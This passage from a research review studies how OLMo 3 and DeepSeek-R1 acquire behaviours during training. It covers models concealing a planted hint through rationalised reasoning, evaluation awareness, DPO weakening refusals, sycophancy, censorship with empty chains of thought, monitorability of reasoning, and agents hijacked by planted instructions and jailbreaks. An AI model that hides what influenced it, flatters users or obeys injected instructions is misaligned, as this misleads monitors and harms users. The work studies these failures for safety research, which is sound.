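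Stated evaluation awareness could explain a small or large part of OLMo 3.1's 15-point safety gain, depending on how often responses mention a test. If 6% of responses mention one and doing so raises their refusal rate by 18 percentage points, the overall refusal rate rises by only about one point. On prompts where half the responses mention a test, the same effect would add nine points. Estimating its share of the gain would require measuring stated awareness on Ai2's own safety tests.

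### Planted hints, stage by stage

The checkpoints can also show when a model learns to hide what influenced it. Dhoot gave the planted-hint test to four OLMo 3 checkpoints: the base model and the models after SFT, DPO and RLVR. The hint, which Chen and colleagues had used at Anthropic, was a block of data above the question that listed a wrong option as the answer. Dhoot chose 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, that the base model answered correctly without a hint in at least two of four attempts. Each checkpoint then answered every question 20 times with the hint. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether the responses that gave the hinted answer concealed the hint's influence.

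| Checkpoint | Followed the hint | Concealed it when following |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 10% of the time | most often |
| SFT | nearly twice as often | 43% |
| DPO | slightly less often than after SFT | more than 50% |
| RLVR | least often | about as often as after DPO |

The base model's high concealment rate means little. In 85% of the cases counted as concealment, the model rambled at length, often repeating the question, without discussing the hint. In most of the rest, it answered before reasoning or without reasoning at all.

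After SFT, the model was easily swayed by the hint but open about it. In about half of the cases Dhoot examined, it worked out the right answer, pointed out that the data above the question disagreed, and then chose the hinted answer. After DPO, it no longer voiced this doubt. It changed a constant or dropped a minus sign partway through so that its calculation gave the hinted option, or reinterpreted the question to make that option correct. This is worse for a monitor than leaving the hint unmentioned, because the chain of thought looks like an honest derivation. The model resisted the hint best after RLVR. When it did follow the hint, it often cited a less direct part of the data, such as a listed success rate of 0.73, and presented its choice as an inference from that.

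In this experiment, the model's chains of thought became less faithful during DPO. The rate of concealment then stayed about the same through reinforcement learning, the stage that safety researchers have worried would reduce faithfulness. A smaller check on 60 questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, suggested the same pattern.

The evidence is still limited. Each stage has one checkpoint, and the concealment rate is based only on responses that followed the hint, perhaps 400 of 2,000 after SFT. The questions on which the model follows the hint may also differ between stages. If SFT made it follow hints it could easily have rejected, and later training removed those cases, the remaining hints might be easier to rationalise. Dhoot also argues that after DPO the model uses its reasoning to justify the hint, since reasoning no longer improved its behaviour compared with answering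 immediately. But the difference at that stage was only two points and not statistically significant. The descriptions of how the model concealed a hint come from Claude's reading of the transcripts, which Dhoot checked by hand.

DPO may have taught the model to rationalise because Qwen3 32B's responses contain more rationalisation, or just less open doubt, than R1's and QwQ-32B's. Researchers can look for either pattern in the 200,000 published pairs. According to Ai2, Goodfire has already used OLMo's open pipeline to predict which behaviours preference training will strengthen or suppress.

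## Tracing OLMo 3's behaviour to its training data

OLMo 3's checkpoints can show when a behaviour appeared. To find out why, researchers also need the text the model was training on at the time, which Ai2 published. If particular examples taught the behaviour, removing them and retraining should prevent it. In 2026 several groups used the data this way to study behaviours ranging from the use of a single word to the model's values.

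### Where the word "wait" comes from

Reasoning models often write "wait" before revisiting a step. The word became several times more common while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, which encouraged the view that reinforcement learning teaches a model to reflect. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traces the word's origin through the training histories of open models.

They gave each model problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics, and counted "wait" in all its spellings:

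rate = 1,000 × uses of "wait" ÷ tokens written

A model that writes the word 12 times in a 3,000-token solution has a rate of 4. Kou and colleagues treated a rate below 0.05, or less than one use in 20,000 tokens, as near absence.

Their main evidence comes from 18 RL-Zero runs on base models that almost never wrote "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs the word stayed nearly absent. In one of these, Open-Reasoner-Zero, accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, while "wait" appeared four times in about 2.4 million tokens. The base model's score was low partly because the prompt format did not suit it. Similar phrases such as "hmm" and "hold on" did not take the place of "wait".

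The exception was General-Reasoner, which was trained from the base version of Qwen3-4B and reached a rate of 0.29. The base model had written "wait" only once in 434,190 tokens. Kou and colleagues suspect that it had already learned the word from the extra reasoning material in Qwen3's pretraining, but they could not check because the data is private. The same recipe applied to the base version of Qwen3-14B gave a rate of 0.04, just under the threshold.

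By contrast, 13 of the 14 models that began without the word took it up after training on another model's written-out reasoning. The other, an NVIDIA model, began its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead, so the habit seems to depend on which model's reasoning is imitated. The table gives rates for some of the families covered so far.

| Model | Rate in the starting model | Rate after training |
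|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | below 0.01 | 3.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 3.93 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 | 3.03 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0 | 1.56 |
| OLMo 3 Think 7B | 4.94 | 4.52 |
| OLMo 3 RL-Zero 7B | 5.07 | 12.68 |

R1-Distill-Llama-8B had a rate of 4.8. Unlike the others in the table, OLMo 3 had a base model that already used the word heavily. The base model's rate rose from 0.04 at the end of general pretraining to 4.03 after mid-training, the second step of base training, for which Ai2 had added reasoning traces to the data.

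The traces are therefore the likely source, but Kou and colleagues can link the word only to a training stage, not to particular examples. Mid-training also changed much else, including the model's accuracy, which rose from 0.1% to 35.7%. To show that the traces were responsible, someone would have to repeat mid-training without them, which the published data makes possible.

### What reinforcement learning does to the word

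Ai2's RL-Zero run more than doubled the rate of the word "wait", which peaked at 17.0 before falling back. At the start, 89% of uses had the standard form "Wait" with a comma, but by the end only 38% did, and the model more often strung several together, as in "Wait, wait". One solution contained the word 36 times.

Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. In the 7-billion-parameter Think model, where it followed SFT and DPO, the rate rose only from 3.9 to 4.5. Kou and colleagues also ran 400 steps of their own reinforcement learning on the same OLMo 3 base model, and the rate fell slightly. In another experiment, they taught a small Qwen2.5 model to write "wait" by fine-tuning it on 512 solutions, which brought its rate to 7.5. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word did not appear in more than 3 million tokens of output, though accuracy had risen from 41.0% to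 77.6%. Responses had also become much shorter, but the word still nearly disappeared when they repeated the experiment with a higher length limit.

A model can therefore become much better at mathematics without using the word "wait", and a detail of the training recipe can make it write the word far more often. The word can still carry meaning. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo 3 the beginnings of solutions, some correct and some with one arithmetic error, and checked whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences.

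| Model | After an error | After correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 base | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| End of RL-Zero | 73.7% | 25.4% |

They summarised how well the word separates the two cases with a measure from signal detection:

d′ = z(rate after an error) − z(rate after correct steps)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. It rose from 0.77 to 1.29, so the word became a better sign of an error even as the model used it more freely. A monitor that treats "wait" as a sign of doubt would have to be recalibrated for each checkpoint. Studies that count such words to measure backtracking face the same problem.

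Using a language model as the judge can be worse than counting words. Ten annotators with PhD-level training agreed on labels for 60 sentences from the base model and the end of the RL-Zero run. By their labels, the share of sentences that revised earlier work rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. By one judge model's labels, it fell from 26.0% to 12.9%. A second judge model roughly matched the annotators. The sample is small, but most of the findings on evaluation awareness and faithfulness also depend on judge models, whose errors may differ from one checkpoint to the next.

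### Predicting what preference training will teach

In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire tried to predict from the preference data alone what DPO would change. It used the 259,922 preference pairs for OLMo 3's non-reasoning Instruct models from Dolci, Ai2's post-training data.

They did most of the analysis with Llama 3.1 8B, after fine-tuning it on Ai2's SFT data. They trained a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features on this model and grouped features that tended to be active together into 814 clusters. One cluster might cover refusals, for example, and another religious texts. They then ran every chosen and rejected response through the model and recorded which features were active.

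A feature counts as +1 for a pair if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen response but not in the rejected one. The reverse counts as −1, and anything else as 0. The pair's score for a cluster is the average over the cluster's features. Suppose a refusal cluster has ten features, of which one passes the threshold only in the chosen response and six only in the rejected one. The score is (1 − 6) ÷ 10 = −0.5, so the chosen response shows fewer signs of refusal than the rejected one.

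Bhalla and colleagues also sorted the pairs into 512 topics, based on the features active in either response, and calculated

effect = mean score within the topic − mean score in all other topics

The subtraction removes differences that run through the whole dataset. If chosen responses are usually longer, for instance, more features will pass the threshold in them whatever the topic. Sorting by the features in both responses, regardless of which was chosen, keeps the preference being measured from influencing the groups. As a further check, they kept an effect only if it had the same sign in both halves of the data.

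To test the predictions, they trained the Llama model with DPO and compared its features before and after, on responses to prompts from Dolci. The predicted changes accounted for about 90% of the variation in the actual ones (R² = 0.9). A second version of the method starts from a type of prompt and identifies how the preferred answers to it differ. It looks for rarer effects, often from prompts that make up about 0.1% of the data, and its R² was 0.58. Both figures come from a Llama model and from prompts in the training set, so they don't show how well the method would predict OLMo 3's behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

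### Losing refusals and restoring them

One prediction was that DPO would make the model refuse less. Goodfire traced this to pairs in which the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Many of these prompts used a fictional setting to excuse the request. In an example from Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the prompt casts the model as a rogue AI in a world without ethics and asks it to find a drug dealer, and the chosen response plays along.

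Bhalla and colleagues then tried to prevent the loss of refusals, this time on OLMo models as well as Llama ones. They computed a refusal direction from each model's SFT checkpoint as the difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts, then used it to give every response a refusal score.

The simplest repair was to delete the pairs in which the rejected response's refusal score exceeded the chosen one's by the most. Another, called reward shaping, keeps every pair but changes the loss:

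loss = −log σ( β × margin + λ × (refusal score of chosen − refusal score of rejected) )

The margin measures how far training has already moved the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In ordinary DPO, λ is 0, and every pair has a weight of 0.5 at the start of training. Here λ is negative. If the chosen response complies and the rejected one refuses, the extra term is positive and lowers the pair's weight. A term of +2 would reduce it from 0.5 to 0.12. If the chosen response refuses and the rejected one complies, the term is negative, and −2 would raise the weight to 0.88. Reward shaping can therefore strengthen refusals more than ordinary DPO on the same data would, whereas filtering can only remove the effect of the pairs it drops.

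The table shows average scores on five safety tests, where higher is safer. Tulu 3 is an older Ai2 dataset.

| Model and preference data | SFT | Ordinary DPO | DPO with 5% of pairs removed | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct, Dolci | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.902 | 0.947 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, Dolci | 0.904 | 0.815 | 0.908 | 0.924 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolci | 0.849 | 0.758 | 0.835 | 0.917 |
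| Llama 3.1 70B, Tulu 3 | 0.911 | 0.775 | 0.917 | 0.957 |

The drop and the repair both appear in real OLMo models. Bhalla and colleagues started from Ai2's official SFT checkpoints and reproduced Ai2's DPO stage, so that only the intervention differed between runs. Leon Bergen, one of the lead researchers, told Ai2 (2026) that they could change one component and measure the effect against the official models, without guessing which part of the pipeline was responsible.

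The drop in safety was small in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, where harmful responses rose from 12.0% to 13.2%, but in the larger model they rose from 9.0% to 14.3%. DPO also made both models more willing to answer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, a benefit the safety score mostly leaves out. The smaller model answered 90% of these requests after SFT and 98% after DPO. With filtering, it answered 93% and was also safer than the SFT checkpoint. Reward shaping gave the best safety score, but the model then answered only 80% of the harmless requests. For the smaller models, the table gives the best of several settings, which may slightly overstate how well the repairs work.

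These findings don't show that DPO made OLMo 3's reasoning models less safe, because Ai2 trained the Think models on a different set of pairs. In Ai2's own tests, the 32-billion-parameter Think model's safety score hardly changed during DPO. Nobody has yet published the same analysis of the Think data, although the pairs are available.

### Habits that survived the repairs

Goodfire's analysis also found that the data rewarded some odder behaviours. Some prompts asked for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The chosen response contained the scene, and the rejected one was a refusal. Other pairs rewarded praising users who asked confused questions about physics, or including links to sources of help. Bhalla and colleagues tested four such behaviours, but only on Llama 3.1 8B.

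| Habit | SFT | DPO | Best repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the benchmark behind a description | 8% | 25% | 23% |
| Fan-fiction clichés (average rating) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
| Invented links in answers to 100 prompts | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise for the user in physics answers (average rating) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |

DPO strengthened all four, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and most of the links remained. To get that reduction, the researchers had deleted 9,732 pairs, nearly 4% of the data, in which the chosen response contained a link. Ai2 describes the fan-fiction result as a change in OLMo, though the published measurements are for Llama.

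The fan fiction suggests one reason filtering fails. Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger group of similar stories in the SFT data. The model had already learned to write them before DPO began, and other pairs that rewarded creative writing might have been enough to elicit them. Removing the offending examples from one stage may leave examples that teach the same behaviour in an earlier one.

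### When removing the examples changes nothing

In 2026, other researchers tested filtering more directly, using the SFT stage of OLMo 3 7B Think. Repeating the full stage for every experiment would have cost too much, so they added a small set of weights to the mid-trained model and trained those weights on about 25,000 examples, or 1% of Ai2's SFT data. They then looked for behaviours that were more common after this training, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

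They used four kinds of method to decide which examples were responsible for each behaviour:

- A gradient method, EK-FAC, estimates how much each training example influenced the model's answers.
- An activation method checks whether training shifted the model's activations on an example in the same direction as on questions that bring out the behaviour.
- A probe scores each example by how much its activations resemble those of responses that show the behaviour.
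- A judge model reads each example and rates how far it might encourage the behaviour.

The first test of these methods used a problem with a known answer. A model trained on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. Each method then selected 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method | Share of removed examples that were bad advice | Misaligned answers after retraining |
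|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Judge model | 97% | 0.0% |

The methods worked here, some of them very well, but they mostly failed on the real SFT data. The researchers removed the 10% or 25% of examples that each method identified as most responsible for a behaviour, then trained again. This generally reduced the behaviour no more than removing the same number of examples at random. Training only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems, still produced many of the behaviours, although those problems had little to do with the behaviours.

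Refusal was the main exception. Removing the training examples identified as its source made the model refuse less, and adding them to the coding-only data restored refusals. Similarly, Bhalla and colleagues repaired refusals by filtering preference pairs. Learning to refuse seems to depend on an identifiable set of examples, perhaps because refusals and the requests that prompt them are both distinctive.

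The researchers think that SFT did not teach most of the other behaviours. Mid-training had already exposed the model to conversations and reasoning like those in the SFT data, including the Tulu 3 dataset, from which Ai2 drew some of its SFT examples. In their view, almost any further training on question-and-answer text makes the model act like an assistant, and the behaviours come with that role.

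To test the idea, they cut off responses from Ai2's own SFT model just before a behaviour appeared and had the mid-trained model continue them. The mid-trained model also showed most of the behaviours, which supports the idea. Only refusing and validating feelings seemed to come from SFT. But filtering did not stop the model from validating feelings, so a behaviour can come from SFT without depending on a removable set of examples.

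They also started again from the OLMo 3 checkpoint before mid-training, and needed four times as much SFT to get a coherent assistant. From this checkpoint, training on a narrow subject reproduced the behaviours less fully, as expected if mid-training had supplied them.

The result for bold text is more doubtful. The researchers removed bold formatting from every training example, yet the model used bold in as many answers as before. In a quick replication, a reader found that removing bold from the right examples did reduce it. The reader also found bold in 69% of the mid-trained model's answers, compared with 29% in the original study, so differences in the questions may explain part of the disagreement.

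A 1% sample may also be too small to represent the full stage. In a check for assistant-like responses, the model trained on the sample passed 49% of the time, compared with 98% for Ai2's SFT model. Filtering might work better after full training.

Other work suggests that a behaviour's source matters more than the choice of model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) filtered the wrong advice used to fine-tune OLMo 3 7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the most influential examples reduced misalignment in all three models, and generally worked best when the influence scores came from the model being trained. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports similar success on Qwen2.5-7B, where training on only the most influential 10% to 20% of examples could make the model worse than training on the whole set. In both studies, the harmful behaviour came from a narrow dataset that researchers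 had built to contain it.

Filtering is much less reliable against subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output never mentions it. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that removing individual tokens worked much better than removing whole examples, which suggests that the signal is in small details of otherwise ordinary text.

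Even then, published data can narrow down the source. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that OLMo 3 7B's tendency to agree with users more than doubled after DPO and persisted through reinforcement learning. Half of the main preference data was pairs of stronger and weaker Qwen3 responses, and the other half was pairs judged by a GPT model. Training on the Qwen pairs alone produced more agreement than training on the GPT-judged ones. Ai2 could therefore change the Qwen pairs without first finding the individual examples responsible.

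Bhalla and colleagues had found little overall change in sycophancy after DPO. They used a broader set of 15 tests, and their Llama model already scored high on these after SFT. The two results may therefore differ because the studies measured sycophancy differently and used different models.

### How OLMo's expressed values change

Values are harder to trace to the training data, because no single type of example teaches them. A 2026 study measured the values OLMo 3 7B Instruct expressed at five points: as a base model, after SFT on the Think data, after SFT on the Instruct data, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. Each of the study's 43,960 questions forced an implicit choice between two of 265 values, such as emotional support and directness. A judge model rated how far each response favoured each value.

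The researchers turned these comparisons into a score for every value with the Bradley–Terry model, which is also used to rank chess players:

P(value A wins over value B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A value that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of their contests.

The ranking changed most during Instruct SFT and DPO, less during Think SFT and least during reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning had little effect because its rewards came from checkable tasks rather than further preference training. After SFT, the model gave more weight to values such as sensitivity to trauma and suitability for a user's age. DPO partly reversed this shift and increased the weight on values such as luxury and sexual freedom. The reversal fits the drop in refusals that Goodfire found with the same preference data.

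The two findings may be largely the same one. For some values, a refusal is the strongest expression. A model can show respect for intellectual property, for instance, by declining to copy something. A model that refuses less will therefore seem to have changed many values at once. The researchers wrote a second set of questions that were less likely to prompt refusals, but values linked to safety still tended to rise and fall together.

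They also tried to predict the changes from the training data. For DPO, they averaged the difference between the model's activations on chosen and rejected responses, then measured how closely this average matched a direction representing each value. The predicted ranking of changes usually correlated with the actual ranking, though the method failed on Think SFT. Using only 1% of the data gave similar predictions. This suggests that the signal is spread across much of the dataset, which would also explain why deleting the most influential 10% of examples often has little effect.

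Finding the most influential example can also be misleading because every behaviour has a highest-scoring example. After DPO, OLMo 3 was more likely to affirm a user's psychotic beliefs. The preference pair with the highest influence score encouraged compliance, but the pair with the lowest score encouraged refusal. The scores don't explain why the pairs that encouraged refusal didn't outweigh those that encouraged compliance.

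The effect of preference training depends partly on the model's existing tendencies. The researchers trained the SFT model on 16,000 preference pairs, then repeated the run with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. The swapped data changed the model's values more, mostly towards refusal. The SFT model already leaned towards refusal, so the data had more effect when it reinforced that tendency than when it opposed it.

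## Research that stayed with DeepSeek-R1

The studies of OLMo 3 relied on training data and checkpoints, which DeepSeek did not release for R1. Even so, researchers kept publishing work on R1 and its relatives long after newer models had appeared. Some of this work was about R1 itself, or about reinforcement learning at a larger scale than OLMo 3's. Other studies could have used a newer model just as well, and researchers seem to have used R1 out of habit.

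### Reinforcement learning on a very large base model

R1-Zero is the clearest case where researchers had to stay with DeepSeek's models, because DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with 671 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. On the hardest of the five levels in the MATH dataset, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

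DeepSeek also looked for signs of reflection. Three experts listed ten words that suggest it, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and the model's use of them rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. DeepSeek concluded that the model had developed reflective strategies by itself.

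The surge in "wait" may have a less dramatic explanation. It came at around step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens and both scores and response lengths jumped, so the new limit may have contributed. Responses had also been getting longer throughout the run, which would raise a plain count of reflective words. And the base model had already seen plenty of reasoning. DeepSeek says its pretraining data included a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages with a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning may have amplified an existing habit, as it did with "wait" in OLMo 3's RL-Zero run.

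Ettinger and colleagues released RL-Zero models with 7 billion parameters, about a hundredth of R1-Zero's size. Because their pretraining data is public, these models are better than R1-Zero for finding out where a habit came from. Experiments on them can't show whether a much larger base model would learn strategies that a small one wouldn't. DeepSeek's results suggest that the starting model matters a great deal, since Qwen2.5-32B scored far below R1-Zero on AIME 2024 after similar training. But Qwen2.5-32B differed from R1-Zero's base model in its data as well as its size.

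Even R1-Zero is of limited use for answering the question, because DeepSeek released only the finished model. Outsiders have to rely on DeepSeek's report for what happened during training. DeepSeek puts the run at about 101,000 processor-hours, or $202,000 at $2 an hour, a small fraction of the cost of training OLMo 3. To repeat it, a laboratory would still need 512 data-centre processors for eight days and its own set of training problems, because DeepSeek has not published the ones it used. None of the Qwen3, Nemotron, Phi, gpt-oss or OLMo 3 releases includes an RL-Zero model of comparable size.

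R1-Zero's language mixing is easier to study in other models. DeepSeek attributes it to a base model trained mostly on Chinese and English, and to the lack of any reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek tested such a reward on a 7-billion-parameter distilled model. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages in its reasoning as training went on. With it, the language stayed stable, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores were slightly lower. A university group could run this experiment on a small Qwen3 or OLMo 3 model.

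### Can people follow the reasoning?

R1-Zero's reasoning was harder to read than R1's, yet it did better on some tests. It scored 75.8% on the science test GPQA Diamond, compared with 71.5% for R1, and 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, compared with 78.8% for R1. The two models differ in too many ways for these results to prove that readability lowers performance, but they raise the worry that training may favour effective reasoning that people cannot follow.

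Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, separate two properties that a monitor depends on. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, which is hard when the chain of thought is full of stray words. Coverage is whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to produce the same output, so a readable chain of thought that skips the decisive step lacks coverage.

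In 2025 Arun Jose reported that R1's chains of thought were often illegible. Jose had R1 answer 100 GPQA Diamond questions three times each, without seeing the answer choices, and had GPT-4o rate how hard the reasoning was to read. Jose used a commercial host, Targon, rather than running the weights directly. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with a different host, Novita.

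| Host | Average illegibility | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose's run) | 4.3 | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Novita (rerun) | 2.3 | 40.5% | 28.8% |

GPT-4o judged the remaining answers partly correct. None of Novita's responses scored above 5 for illegibility, whereas Jose had reported scores above 7 for 29.4% of responses. On the questions where Targon's reasoning had been hardest to read, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both hosts stored the weights at the same 8-bit precision, so compression is unlikely to explain the difference. Targon had probably set the model up badly.

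Jose found the rerun convincing and agreed that faulty hosting had undermined some of the paper's claims. Jose added that illegible text could still help a model more than no text, even if clear reasoning would help it most. The rerun did not test this or cover R1-Zero. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes similar trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models, though researchers have observed such reasoning in OpenAI's models.

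R1 is too large for most laboratories to run themselves, so they rent it from hosts whose settings they cannot inspect. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so they have no official version to compare it with. A team that can load Qwen3-32B or gpt-oss-20b on its own processor avoids this problem.

Later work on legibility treats R1 as one model among many. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tests whether a strong model's reasoning helps a weaker model, which matters if developers use small, cheap models as monitors. The researchers collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. They then gave two small models the start of a chain of thought and had them finish the task.

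transfer utility = average accuracy of the small models across all the points where the text was cut

If a small model is right 20% of the time after reading a quarter of the text, 40% after half, 60% after three quarters and 80% after all of it, the transfer utility over those four points is 50%. The table gives some of the rankings.

| Model | Its own accuracy | Rank for transfer utility, of 12 |
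|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 70% | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81% | 10 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 68% | 11 |

The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, was among the least helpful to the small models. Its reasoning is short, and the highest-ranked models tended to write a lot. Length doesn't fully explain the ranking, though, which stayed broadly similar (a correlation of 0.73) after Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for it. The distilled model ranked far below R1-0528, so imitating one R1 model's reasoning did not make a student's reasoning as useful as that of the updated R1.

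The measure uses only chains of thought that reached the right answer, on problems that all the large models solved, so it provides little evidence about incorrect or misleading reasoning. It predicted fairly well whether weak monitors could check mathematics and logic, but it was less accurate for reasoning that depends on facts.

Researchers no longer need R1 to study legibility in general. Kimi K2 Thinking ranks above it, and gpt-oss is a useful contrast. R1-Zero is harder to replace because DeepSeek trained it without first showing it examples of readable reasoning.

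### Political censorship in the weights

R1 avoids many questions about Chinese politics even when people run the downloaded model themselves. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected questions on sensitive topics from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write more. They removed any that three American models treated as unsafe, and kept the 10,030 that R1 still censored. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of these cases and refused outright in the rest. The chain of thought was empty in both kinds of response.

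That makes chain-of-thought monitoring difficult, because a monitor can detect that the reasoning is missing but has no text to search for a motive. The censorship was also very consistent. Naseh and colleagues wrote 30 new questions in each of 96 categories, and R1 censored every question in 66 of those categories.

They then gave the original 10,030 questions to DeepSeek's other models. DeepSeek-V3 censored 13.4% of them, and the six distilled models censored between 0.15% and 0.30%. R1's rate is 100% by construction, which somewhat exaggerates the gap, but the distilled models clearly didn't inherit the censorship.

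One likely reason is that the distilled models' training examples contained very little censorship. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan, began to censor other Chinese topics, and sometimes skipped its reasoning on unrelated science questions. A small amount of such data is enough to pass censorship on. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on the same 800,000 or so examples as the distilled models, then put it through a last stage of reinforcement learning that included the reward for safe responses. That stage may have added much of R1's censorship, but testing this would require the checkpoint from just before it, which DeepSeek has not released.

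R1 behaved differently in an audit through DeepSeek's own programming interface. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics that had featured in articles censored in China. They compared the chain of thought with the answer:

relevance score = 100 × topic words in the answer ÷ topic words in the chain of thought

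Twelve topics got no answer, and for four of these the interface returned an error message about risky content. Another 72 topics, or 11.1%, scored zero, meaning that R1 used the topic's words in its reasoning but none of them in its answer. This happened with none of the 20 uncontroversial topics that Qiu and colleagues used for comparison. Counting words is a crude measure, since an answer can discuss a topic in other terms. Still, R1's chain of thought sometimes contained material that its answer left out.

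The two studies differ in language, wording and how they chose their topics, so their results are not competing estimates of a single rate. They also tested different things, since an audit of an online service measures the model together with any filters around it. The four error messages evidently came from a filter. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) uses R1's censorship to illustrate this distinction between model and service. Because R1's weights are public, researchers can run the model without the service to see which behaviour remains, or fine-tune it to answer the suppressed questions, neither of which is possible with a closed model.

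Studying what R1 itself censors requires R1, but safety researchers are often more interested in whether they can get a model to reveal something it knows and has learned to deny. By 2026 they were using Qwen3 to study this. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) wanted an alternative to model organisms, whose artificial secrets may be unusually easy to find. Qwen3 often makes false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, but it sometimes answers correctly, so it must know at least some of the facts.

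Researchers built a test of 90 questions, with more than 1,500 facts to check the answers against, and tried a range of methods for getting truthful answers from Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen3 model. The most effective were showing the model examples of truthful answers, fine-tuning it on honest responses about unrelated subjects, and having it continue plain text instead of replying in a chat. No method removed all the false statements. Asking the model whether its own response was false detected falsehoods nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. Turning reasoning on made little difference to honesty.

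Casademunt and colleagues wanted models that fit on a single processor, which ruled out the full R1 for most of the study. They rejected the 70-billion-parameter distilled model because it made far fewer false statements than R1, in line with what Naseh and colleagues had found. R1-0528 appears only at the end, as one of three large models on which the best methods also worked. They chose the questions by how often Qwen3-32B got them wrong, so the results do not show which developer's model is the most censored.

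### Official evaluations

Governments, by contrast, tested R1 because many people were using it. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published results for R1, R1-0528 and the later DeepSeek V3.1. It compared them with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some of them private.

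NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives three main results on security and censorship:

- Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In simulations, some sent phishing emails or ran malware.
- With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
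- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

CAISI's task was partly political, and its announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary saying that American AI "dominates". A ratio such as 12 to 1 is also hard to interpret without the underlying rates. The jailbreak result is easier to believe because DeepSeek's own tests of R1 without the company's filter were consistent with it. R1-0528 was also the most resistant of the three DeepSeek models, so the choice of model did not inflate the gap.

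CAISI soon moved on to newer models but kept R1 as a reference point. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, describes R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Kimi K2 Thinking matched R1-0528 in Chinese, agreeing with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, but agreed with only 7% in English, so a test in English alone can miss much of a model's censorship. Naseh and colleagues had also found that censorship varied by language. When they translated their questions, the original R1 censored 99.6% in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi.

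By May 2026 CAISI was testing R1's successor. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* estimates that the new model was about eight months behind the best American ones. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to rule out a faulty setup, and a check like this would have caught the problem in Jose's study. The evaluation covers only capability and cost, so CAISI's findings on hijacking, jailbreaks and censorship in DeepSeek's models still come from the 2025 evaluation of R1 and V3.1 and may not describe V4.

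### Models from before and after distillation

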